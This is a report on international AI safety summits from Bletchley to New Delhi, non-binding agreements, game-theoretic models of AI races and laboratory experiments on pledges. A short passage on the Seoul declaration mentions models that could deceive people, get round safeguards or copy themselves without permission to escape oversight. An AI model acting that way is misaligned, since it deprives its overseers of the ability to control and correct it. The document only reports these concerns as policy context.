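# Coordination of national AI safety policies and the effectiveness of non-binding summits

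## What AI safety summits are and what it means for them to work

AI safety summits are international meetings at which governments discuss the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, usually with the leading AI companies present, and endorse a joint declaration. The British government hosted the first one at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted summits since then, and Switzerland will host the next in June 2027. None of the declarations so far creates a legal duty, so a government can ignore one it has signed without facing a court or a fine.

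Over the same years, governments have written their own AI safety rules and companies have made their own promises. Supporters of the summits hope the meetings bring these separate efforts together, while critics doubt the meetings change much. The two sides often mean different things by whether a summit "works", and a summit can succeed in one sense without succeeding in another.

### Frontier AI and why it concerns other countries

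The summits began as meetings about "frontier AI". The UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) uses the term for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, as well as for narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm. The definition changes as the technology advances, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. It also sets no fixed threshold of size or skill by which a regulator could tell which models count today.

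The signatories worried that people might deliberately misuse a model, or that developers might lose control of one because it behaves in ways they did not intend, which researchers call the alignment problem. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and accepted that "serious, even catastrophic, harm" was possible. They also conceded that the risks are hard to predict because nobody fully understands what these models can do.

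Six months later, ministers in Seoul were more specific. Their statement, which appears in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), describes models that could help non-state groups develop or use chemical and biological weapons. It also describes models that might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting themselves without permission.

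An AI model built in one country can do harm in others. A company in California can sell access over the internet to customers in Nairobi or Jakarta. Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training, and nobody can recall them once other people have downloaded them. A new pathogen or a piece of malicious software crosses borders just as easily. People in most countries therefore depend on safety tests that a handful of foreign companies run under foreign law. Competition makes this worse, because a government that slows its own developers down for testing may fear that rivals elsewhere will not do the same. Restraint is therefore a cooperation problem in which all gain if everyone holds back, but each gains more by not doing so.

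### The summit series

| Date | Host | Name | Main text | Who signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | AI Seoul Summit | Seoul Declaration (leaders) and Seoul Ministerial Statement | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU. China signed neither |
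| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | AI Action Summit | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, including China but not the US or the UK |
| 16–21 February 2026 | India | AI Impact Summit | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the US, China and the UK |
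| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland, with the United Arab Emirates as co-chair | Geneva AI Summit | None yet | |
| 2028 | United Arab Emirates | Not yet announced | None yet | |

The Paris names come from the list that the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, and The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) confirms that the United States and the United Kingdom did not add their names. The published totals for New Delhi vary. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) gave 88 countries and international organisations, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gave 89 countries and the EU. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names.

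Eight countries and the EU have endorsed the leaders' text at every summit: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. The United States and China both endorsed it only at Bletchley and New Delhi, so a long list of signatures may not include both of the countries that matter most for frontier models. Longer lists also do not mean that governments agree on more. The summit's name dropped "safety" after Bletchley, and the word does not appear in the New Delhi Declaration.

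The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the next summit's theme as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The United Arab Emirates will help chair that summit before hosting its own in 2028, according to Sharjah 24's *UAE to host 2028 Artificial Intelligence Summit* (2026). The series still has no settled institutional form. The Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes an online workshop in May 2026 where Swiss officials said they wanted to give the series' results some continuity without duplicating the United Nations' own dialogue on AI governance. Latin American participants there complained of "summit proliferation", meaning too many overlapping AI governance meetings.

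A few actors recur throughout this report. The United States is home to most of the companies that build frontier models, so American rules, or the lack of them, have effects well beyond its borders. China has the other large group of developers. It signed the declaration at Bletchley but was absent when a smaller group of governments discussed safety testing there the next day. The European Union represents its member states at the summits and has a binding AI law, the AI Act. The United Kingdom convened the first summit and set up a government institute to test advanced models. Middle powers, countries with influence but no leading frontier developer, want a say over the technology, and Fortune reported that many people hoped New Delhi would help them keep its benefits from being concentrated in a few American and Chinese firms. The leading companies hold the models, which is why ten of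 them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined the governments in the session that the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) describes.

### Declarations, treaties and domestic law

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law. A state that joins one has a legal duty to observe its terms. If it breaks them, the other parties can demand reparations or take countermeasures, which are retaliatory steps that would otherwise be unlawful. A non-binding agreement creates no such duty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that breaking one has no consequences in international law. Under domestic law, a legislature imposes duties on people and companies in its own territory, and regulators and courts enforce them. Even a binding treaty on frontier AI would primarily oblige governments,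 and most of them would have to pass domestic laws before its terms applied to companies.

Companies also make promises at the summits, so a useful definition of a non-binding agreement is a broad one: a text that states or companies endorse without creating legal obligations or penalties. International lawyers use a narrower definition. Fife (2026), in *Non-legally binding international agreements*, presented a provisional definition from the drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the UN body that studies and clarifies international law. It covers written agreements among states and international organisations that do not in themselves create rights or obligations under international law. The committee deliberately excluded private entities.

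The two kinds of text can be hard to tell apart because governments rarely use the word "treaty" consistently. Under the committee's draft, a text's status depends on what the participants intended. A clause stating that the text is not legally binding is normally enough to establish that it isn't. Without one, lawyers weigh all the available evidence together, including the circumstances in which the participants adopted the text and how they behaved afterwards. The Bletchley Declaration has no such clause, but it appears to be non-binding. Its signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", often only "as appropriate", and it has no provisions for ratification or disputes. The Paris statement's status is clearer. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025), a notice to member states about the vote to endorse the statement, has the heading "Approval of an NBI",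 presumably a non-binding instrument. Italy attached a note saying it would decide later whether to join one of the statement's initiatives.

Governments can disagree about whether an agreement is binding. The United States regarded the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as non-binding, while Iran insisted that it was binding.

Legal form is also a poor guide to how much an agreement requires of states. Bodansky (2016) points out that the Paris climate agreement is a treaty, yet some of its provisions create no legal obligation. Conversely, Bradley and colleagues note that a non-binding agreement can have precise terms, deep commitments and even an enforcement mechanism. Bodansky also observes that states may stay out of an agreement or promise less if they would be legally bound, so governments may have good reason to prefer a non-binding one.

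The United States has a further reason to prefer non-binding agreements, because a binding AI treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. The executive branch holds that it can make non-binding agreements on practically any topic without asking Congress. According to Bradley and colleagues, President Clinton sent the Senate about 23 treaties a year, President Obama about five a year, and President Biden three in total by the end of 2022.

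Signatories may lose less by going without a treaty than the legal contrast suggests. International law has no police force, and states often keep treaties to protect their reputation or because they expect others to reciprocate. Both motives can operate without a treaty, so Bradley and colleagues conclude that non-binding agreements often function much like binding ones. But Hathaway, in *Nonbinding International Agreements*, lists things that negotiators can get only, or more readily, from a binding agreement, such as the use of domestic courts and a clearer signal that a state is serious. The AI summits currently offer neither.

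### Output, outcome, impact and counterfactual effect

An output is a text or a body that a summit creates. An outcome is a change in what governments or companies do. An impact is a reduction in the risk itself.

At the Seoul summit, for example, leaders declared an ambition to link national AI safety institutes, the government-backed bodies that test advanced models, in an international network. The network is an output. If its members' tests led a company to fix a dangerous weakness before releasing a model, that would be an outcome. If fewer people could then get a model's help in making a weapon, that would be an impact. Outputs don't always lead to outcomes, or outcomes to impacts. Institutes may publish test methods that no company adopts, and attackers may soon find a way around a company's fix.

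Outputs are the easiest to count, which helps explain why hosts talk about them so much. Impact is the hardest to measure, because the worst harms are rare. A year without a catastrophe could mean that safety measures worked or that the danger was never great that year.

Compliance, meaning that a signatory does what it promised, does not fit neatly into this sequence, because a signatory can comply without changing anything. Even full compliance may show only that the promises were easy to keep. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala observes that some international agreements require deep policy changes while others "simply ratify the status quo ante".

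What matters more is the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the agreement:

effect = (result with the agreement) − (result without it)

The share of companies that keep a promise does not show how much the promise changed their conduct. Suppose ten companies promise to publish a safety framework, a set of rules for testing their models and for what they will do if the models become too dangerous. Nine publish one, but seven of them would have done so anyway. Compliance is 90 per cent, and the promise changed the conduct of two companies. Now suppose the same ten promise to let outsiders test every model before release. Only three do, and none of them would have done so otherwise. Compliance is 30 per cent, but this promise changed the conduct of three companies.

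Nobody can observe what governments and companies would have done without a summit, so researchers have to estimate it. They can compare signatories with similar non-signatories, but the governments and companies that sign may be the ones that already planned to act. They can compare conduct before and after a summit, but much else changes in AI within a few months. They can also ask officials why they acted, but officials tend to credit their own summits.

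The Global Network Initiative reports that participants at the workshop in May 2026 asked the Swiss hosts for reviews between summits and a public register of commitments with named owners and deadlines. Such a register would make compliance far easier to check, but it would not show how much of that compliance would have happened anyway.

### Coordination and mere resemblance

The claim that summits coordinate national policies raises a similar difficulty. Policy convergence means national rules become more alike, whether or not governments arranged it, while coordination requires governments to adjust their choices to one another.

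Two states might both require AI companies to report serious incidents, using forms with the same fields. Their officials may have agreed on a common form so that a company would need to fill it in only once, or each state may have independently chosen the same obvious questions about what went wrong, when, and who was harmed. The forms alone would not show which happened, but it matters later, when one state wants to add a question about cyberattacks. If the states coordinated, its officials have a reason to consult their counterparts first, and someone to call. Otherwise, the forms diverge and companies have to complete both.

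Similar rules are therefore weak evidence of coordination, so researchers also look for signs of contact, such as cross-references. A cross-reference is an explicit mention in one policy text of another government's or forum's text, definition or institution. The leaders in Seoul wrote that they were building on Bletchley. The Paris signatories commended both earlier summits and acknowledged work by the UN, the OECD (a club of mostly wealthy democracies) and the G7. The New Delhi signatories named no earlier summit and referred only in general terms to "existing international and other initiatives". A cross-reference shows that the drafters knew of another text and chose to mention it, but it may only be diplomatic courtesy. Officials can also coordinate closely without writing about it, so a count of cross-references needs other evidence to support it.

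That other evidence comes from several sources. Game theorists have worked out when promises can hold without penalties, and experimenters have tested such promises in the lab. Comparisons of national laws can reveal convergence and, where drafters left evidence of it, coordination. The record of the summits and joint testing by safety institutes can show outputs and the first outcomes, while audits of companies measure compliance. Non-binding agreements on other subjects have run for much longer than the AI summits, in some cases long enough for researchers to try to estimate their counterfactual effect.

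## What theory predicts when promises cannot be enforced

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game theorist lists the players, the choices open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of choices, which is a number showing how much that player values the result. The theorist then looks for an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own.

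A promise without penalties leaves the payoffs roughly as they were, but it can change what one government expects another to do. Three small games with invented payoffs illustrate when that is enough to produce cooperation, as it sometimes is.

### Three games between two governments

Suppose two governments must each choose the form on which AI companies report serious incidents. If both choose the same form, companies fill it in once and officials can pool the reports, so each government gets a payoff of 2. If the forms differ, each gets 0. If the governments don't talk, they may easily end up with different forms. But if one announces that it will use form A, the other does best by using form A too, and the first then does best by keeping its word, so the promise needs no enforcement.

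This is a coordination problem, in which everyone gains by making matching choices and no one gains by departing from them. Even if each government slightly prefers its own form and they argue about which to adopt, neither gains by abandoning the chosen form afterwards. Abbott (2000), in *International “Standards” and International Governance*, points out that standards play very different roles in different circumstances. A standard for the layout of a form needs no enforcement, but one for how many months a company must spend on testing may, because a country can gain by quietly falling short of it.

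The second game is about that temptation. Each government either makes its companies test a new model thoroughly or lets them rush it out. In each cell, the first number is government A's payoff and the second is government B's.

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A rushes | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B tests, A gets 5 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 1 by rushing and 0 by testing. So A rushes whatever it expects B to do, B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 when each could have had 3 if both had tested. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a cooperation problem.

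Suppose both governments promise at a summit to test. A gains 2 by breaking its promise if it believes B, and 1 if it doesn't, so the promise alone changes nothing. It also doesn't show whether a government plans to test, because one that plans to rush also wants the other side to test, and so would sign.

In the third game, testing is the best choice as long as the other side does it too:

| | B tests | B rushes |
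|---|---|---|
| A tests | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A rushes | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt, named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The game has two equilibria, one in which both governments test and one in which both rush. Let p be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an expected payoff of 4p and rushing gives it 3 for certain, so A tests only if 4p ≥ 3, or p ≥ 0.75.

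In this case, a promise can change what a government does. If A puts the chance that B will test at 0.6, testing is worth 2.4 to A and it rushes, although both governments would rather both test. If a summit raises that estimate to 0.8, testing is worth 3.2 and A tests, even though no court or fine enforces the promise. Governments can also reduce the trust needed. If a lone tester got 2 instead of 0, perhaps because other countries shared its costs, the chance needed for A to test would drop from 0.75 to 0.5.

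How far a government should believe such a promise depends on whether the other would gain by making it falsely. In the table, a government that rushes gets 3 whatever the other does, so it has no reason to lie about its plans. If it instead got 3.5 when the other tests, both would still prefer testing together, but a government too nervous to test would have a reason to promise testing so that the other tests. The promise would then be less credible, and the trust a government needs before it tests would rise to about 0.86.

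### Repeated games and the speed of detection

Governments face this choice repeatedly as they release new models, write new rules and meet again, so a government that cheats today may suffer for it later. Suppose the two governments play the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, and each tests until it sees the other rush, then rushes in every later round.

How well this threat works depends on how much governments care about the future. The discount factor, written δ, measures this. It is a number between 0 and 1 that gives today's value of a payoff of 1 in the next round. A government that always tests gets

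3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A government that cheats gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Testing is at least as good if 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. A promise with no legal force can hold if next round's payoffs are worth at least half as much as today's, because each side can withdraw its own restraint.

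That result assumes that each government sees the other's cheating by the next round. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheat collects 5 in each of them before payoffs fall to 1. The condition becomes 3 ≥ 5 − 4δᵏ, or

δᵏ ≥ 0.5

When k = 1, this is the earlier result. When k = 4, δ must be at least 0.84, and when k = 12, it must be at least about 0.94. The longer cheating stays hidden, the more patient both governments must be.

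The discount factor can also include the chance that the race ends. If a round is a month and there is a 10 per cent chance each month that somebody wins the AI race outright, making later retaliation useless, then even a perfectly patient government has δ = 0.9. The condition then holds for k up to 6, so a government gains by cheating if detection takes seven months.

Verification can therefore partly substitute for enforcement. Governments need to learn fairly quickly whether others are keeping the promise, and they need a response that hurts those who break it. Raustiala (2010) notes in *Information and International Agreements* that a lack of information about performance is often a major barrier to cooperation. This need for information also gives negotiators a reason to choose promises that outsiders can check. A promise to let a particular institute test a model before release is much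 easier to check than a promise to test carefully.

Even good detection does not guarantee cooperation. Both governments rushing in every round is still an equilibrium, since neither gains by being the only one to test. A false alarm could also set off permanent retaliation against a government that had kept its word. And if both governments know which round is the last, the threat of retaliation fails. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both rush then. Since they will rush in the last round anyway, they have no reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The theory gives the least reason to expect cooperation when governments think one breakthrough will soon settle everything.

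### Why governments still choose informal texts

Governments often choose non-binding texts and leave out monitoring, even though promises that cannot be enforced are already fragile. Guzman, a legal scholar, finds this puzzling because both choices make states' own commitments less credible.

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, explains why governments sometimes avoid treaties. A treaty makes a promise more credible by staking the nation's reputation on it. An informal agreement is less visible, avoids the politics of ratification, can be made quickly and quietly, and is easier to change or abandon. Important agreements can be informal, as was the deal that ended the Cuban missile crisis. Other scholars of "soft law", rules with weak or no legal obligation, add that it lets states keep more of their sovereignty and helps them compromise when they are unsure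 how a problem will develop. That last reason fits AI well, since a binding rule about today's tests could be outdated before enough countries ratified it.

Lipson also describes an informal promise that depended on reciprocity, much as promises do in the repeated game. The United States never ratified SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, but the Reagan administration said it "would not undercut" the treaty as long as the Soviets did the same. In 1985 President Reagan accused them of testing a missile that the treaty prohibited, and reserved the right to respond in proportion.

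Informality weakens agreements to different degrees in the three games. Two governments that want the same reporting form lose almost nothing by keeping their agreement informal. In the stag hunt, an informal pledge gives less reassurance because it is less visible. In the prisoner's dilemma, an informal agreement is easy to abandon, so it adds little to whatever deterrence the threat of retaliation provides.

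### High compliance and shallow promises

States mostly keep their international agreements, and they rarely punish one another for breaches. Some scholars concluded from this that enforcement matters little. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call these scholars the "managerial" school and reply that the same record may be much less encouraging.

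They tell a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting music budgets is harmful. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75 per cent less than before, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras in both districts make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But orchestras with little rehearsal time pick easier music. In the same way, states that cannot enforce a demanding agreement tend to sign an easy one and comply with it.

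Downs and colleagues define the "depth of cooperation" as the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, deeper agreements need stronger punishment because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without an agreement, and the discount factor is 0.95. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut deeper than 37.19 per cent.

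They also cite two arms treaties as evidence. SALT II required real cuts in missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 per cent, close to what both sides had planned. The Washington Naval Treaty of the early 1920s required much more, and cheating was far more common. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 per cent larger than announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit.

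Members of the managerial school, led by Abram and Antonia Chayes, instead attribute states' broken promises to vague texts, a lack of money or expertise, and events that governments cannot control. They recommend better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. Some of this applies to AI, since a government with no specialists cannot keep a promise to test frontier models, however sincere it is.

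The two sides explain the same case differently. From 1954 to 1978 an international agreement limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 negotiators switched to requiring separate tanks for ballast water, so that it would not mix with oil, and compliance became almost perfect. The managerial school credits transparency, because a port official can check a ship's equipment far more easily than its conduct in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could also detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The case supports both explanations, so it does not help us choose between them.

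Another reply is that penalties may exist without appearing in the text. *What's left out and why?* proposes looking for them by predicting which agreements should need punishment provisions, then examining those that lack them. A government caught rushing might lose access to other countries' chips or test results, though no declaration mentions either penalty. The repeated game relies on such unwritten penalties, and Downs and colleagues accept that the most effective punishment may well come from individual states acting alone.

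Downs and colleagues also concede that, in their view, changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than all dispute settlement and enforcement combined, because they reduce the temptation to cheat. A summit might reduce that temptation if it convinced ministers that rushing AI development is dangerous to their own country. But Downs and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how to produce such changes on demand.

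Deep agreements may also need to be small. Downs and colleagues suggest that a small group can set and enforce a higher standard, which may be why many deep agreements have few members. They leave open whether states must always choose between depth and breadth. Still, a declaration with about 90 signatories, like New Delhi's, has to be acceptable to all of them.

### Companies have payoffs of their own

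Governments make the promises, but companies build and release the models. Suppose that testing a model properly would delay its release and cost the company $300 million. Skipping the tests adds one percentage point to the chance of an accident that would do $100 billion of harm, and the company would pay for a tenth of that harm. Skipping the tests then does $1 billion of harm on average, but the company pays for only $100 million of it, which is less than the tests would cost, so it skips them.

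A summit declaration doesn't change this calculation. The government would have to change it at home by requiring the tests, making the company pay for more of the harm, or subsidising the testing. So a government can sign in good faith and still fail to do what it promised.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to a less cautious rival. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence on how well these work over time.

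Customers can instead give AI developers a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models businesses that build products on an AI model and bear costs when it is unsafe. These businesses will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. The paper assumes that the businesses are alike. Its mechanism covers only harms that paying customers feel, such as a leak of a bank's client data, and not harms to strangers, such as the release of a pathogen.

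The number of companies also matters. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates a company's reasons for racing into impatience, the risk that its speed imposes on everyone else, and competition for the prize of being first. It also reports a result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources towards speed. A government with several frontier developers therefore has to manage the race among them before it can promise other countries restraint.

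### Formal models of AI races

The three games leave out things that matter in a real race, such as who is ahead and how fast safety research is progressing. Several recent models add them.

In the model of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two companies choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed, slower rate. Whenever the more advanced company runs ahead of safety knowledge, both companies risk a disaster that ends the profits of both. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, compared with what a company gains from a better model:

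| Danger of racing | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Low | Racing only |
| Intermediate | Racing, or both keeping pace with safety knowledge |
| High | Keeping pace only |

The middle case resembles the stag hunt. In one of their examples, a leader whose rival keeps racing gets 0.3396 for each unit of its starting profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races, so it races. Yet two evenly matched companies that kept pace with safety knowledge forever would each get 0.4.

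Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that companies see each other's models only on release, while more advanced models stay hidden inside the laboratories. In much of the middle case, restraint holds only if the delay before rivals see a model is short enough. During the delay, a company that cheats builds a lead that its rival can never win back. This is a continuous version of the k-round problem. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting outside evaluators follow their internal work. But if the danger is low enough, no amount of transparency makes restraint an equilibrium.

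Transparency can also backfire. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a company that stops can never start again, and each suspects that the other might be a type that never stops. When trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each company would rather see its rival stop first. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, companies that know too much about a rival's progress may skimp on safety. Governments may therefore want to check whether a promise has been kept without revealing exactly how far ahead anyone is.

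Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two governments, a leader and a follower about six months behind, that consider pausing frontier development together. Each gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other responds too late, and 0.6 if it waits while the other advances. This is a prisoner's dilemma, but the governments can pay for inspections. Cheating stops paying once the chance of catching it in time reaches

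(3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 0.32

The same calculation for the testing game above, (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), gives 0.5, which was also the minimum discount factor. In both cases, the threshold rises as cheating becomes more tempting. Deterrence is also limited, because at 0.32 a secret advance would still succeed about two times in three.

Gan's main result is that such an agreement gets harder to keep even if nobody cheats. Companies keep installing chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later moves faster. The follower would need 12 months to catch the paused leader at the start, but less than six after two years. Inspectors must therefore work faster, which costs more, until the inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to one side. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of inspections delays it to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost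 prevents any agreement from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its programme after an alarm, it happens after 10.9 months.

More evenly matched rivals have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no agreement between the two would hold. Gan also finds that if both sides carry out the same verified safety research during the pause, cooperation is worth more and lasts until month 25.5. These dates are illustrative, because Gan chose the payoffs and says there is no evidence to guide two of the main inputs. The direction of the result is more useful, because it means checks that are adequate when governments sign may not be adequate two years later. Even with good inspections, it remains an equilibrium for both sides to race.

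### Which game is AI safety?

Theory's predictions differ across the items on a summit's agenda. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of strategic scenarios for testing AI models, matches standard-setting to coordination, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and capability races to the prisoner's dilemma. It matches brinkmanship to chicken, a game in which each side wants the other to back down but neither wants a collision. Common definitions, reporting forms and test methods fall fairly clearly under coordination. The disagreement is over whether governments will hold back their own developers.

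*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the prisoner's dilemma is the right model. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Countries competing for security care about relative capability, so each one's payoff is its own capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Falling behind is an immediate danger and losing control of AI is a later one, so both countries cut safety to the minimum.

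The formula does not always produce a dilemma. Suppose rushing gives a country 2 units of capability and testing gives it 1. If ψ is 1.5, each country gets −1 when both rush and −0.5 when both test, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 1 when both rush and 0.5 when both test. Both then prefer to race, which game theorists call deadlock, and a summit cannot make them better off by getting both to test unless the payoffs include the risk of accidents. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from payoffs of this kind and adds the risk of ruin. Over a whole race, two safe players get 59 each, while two unsafe players each get 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. Safety is better for both only if the risk of ruin exceeds about 13 per cent.

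*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the race is a stag hunt because racing is dangerous even for the winner. In its model, each country gets a payoff of 5 if neither races. A country that races alone gets 3, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If both race, each gets something between 0 and 3. Whatever that value is, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is at least 0.6. This threshold is lower than in the testing game, but here a country that plans to race gains if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to promise falsely that it will hold back too.

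The disagreement is about whether a government would still rush if it were certain its rival would hold back. Public statements don't settle the question. According to Fudenberg and Koh, an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that all his competitors would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Players in a stag hunt would give these answers, but players in a prisoner's dilemma might too, since they lose nothing by saying so.

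Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that whether governments race or pause depends on how bad they think losing control of AI would be. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If two governments give catastrophe little weight, both race, especially when they are nearly level. If they give it very great weight, both pause without needing any promise. Between these extremes, each will pause if it trusts the other to, so diplomacy can decide the outcome. A smaller prize for winning makes a pause easier to sustain. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a pause is still limited but growing as experts and the public take the danger more seriously.

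The two governments may differ in how they see the danger and in how close they are to winning. Under some conditions in the model, the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. Reassurance doesn't help in this case, because the country behind would race even if it fully believed the leader's promise. To stop, it would have to change its mind about the danger or see less to gain from winning.

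## What experiments show about pledges without penalties

Experimenters can measure how far a pledge reassures people. They have volunteers play the same game for real money, let only some groups exchange pledges, and compare the results. This gives a direct estimate of the pledges' effect. A pledge in these games is a player's statement of what they intend to do, and the player is free to ignore it.

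### Talking before choosing

*Communication in Coordination Games* (Cooper, DeJong and colleagues, 1992) compared two-player games in which neither player, one player or both could announce a plan. In one kind of game, which resembles the stag hunt, players always reached the better equilibrium when both could send messages, but not when only one could. This is probably because a one-way message reassures the receiver but tells the sender nothing about the other player's plans. In games that included a cooperative strategy, messages from one player improved results, but messages from both did not always reduce coordination failures.

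People cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma when they can talk to each other, even though in theory a promise should change nothing. Across 45 measured effects from experiments on such dilemmas, communication increased cooperation by an average of about one standard deviation (d = 1.01), so a typical player who could communicate was more cooperative than roughly five in six players who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (d = 1.21) than written messages (d = 0.46). If ministers behave like the volunteers in these experiments, that is a reason to meet in person rather than exchange drafts.

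*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) reviewed 35 years of prisoner's dilemma experiments and found that pure self-interest usually fails to predict what people do. It gets the direction of the effect of monetary stakes wrong and leaves out factors that matter, such as the content of the instructions. Different instructions might therefore have changed any of the results below.

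### Six players and a shared loss

Summits deal with larger groups and with dangers that everyone would suffer together. The standard laboratory version of this problem comes from Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six players each got €40 and had ten rounds to put €120 into a common account. If they fell short, they risked losing all the money they had kept. When the risk was 90 per cent, half the groups reached the target. At 50 per cent one group in ten did, and at 10 per cent none did. The last result is unsurprising, since a player who paid nothing would keep €36 on average, against €20 for one who paid a fair share.

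That game had no pledges. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, added them, with 240 students at the University of Magdeburg in 40 groups of six. They fixed the chance of loss at 50 per cent. Anyone with six volunteers, €240 and linked computers could run the version with pledges and unequal wealth:

1. Each player gets €40 and a nickname, so that nobody knows who is who.
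2. In rounds 1 to 3 the computer decides. Three players must pay €4 a round and the other three pay nothing. The common account now holds €36, three "poor" players have €28 left and three "rich" players still have €40.
3. Each player types in the total they intend to pay over the remaining seven rounds. The screen then shows everyone's pledge and what the account would hold if all of them kept their word.
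4. In rounds 4 to 7 all players choose at the same moment whether to pay €0, €2 or €4. After each round the screen shows what each of them paid.
5. The players make a second pledge, for the last three rounds.
6. Rounds 8 to 10 work like rounds 4 to 7.
7. If the account holds at least €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a volunteer draws one of two table tennis balls from a bag. One ball lets the players keep their money and the other takes all of it.

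After round 3, the group still needs €84, or €2 from each player in each remaining round. If everyone pays that, the rich players end with €26 and the poor with €14. If everyone stops paying, the rich can expect €20 and the poor €14. The poor therefore gain nothing from an equal split and have little reason to pay unless the rich offer to pay more. In the versions with equal wealth, the computer makes all six players pay €2 in each of the first three rounds. Each can then expect €20 if everyone keeps paying and €17 if everyone stops, which makes the game a kind of stag hunt.

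| Groups that reached €120 | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Pledges helped in both cases, and they helped more when the players had something to argue about. But the samples are small: across the two rows, 13 of 20 groups succeeded with pledges and 7 of 20 without. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in favour of pledges about one time in 18.

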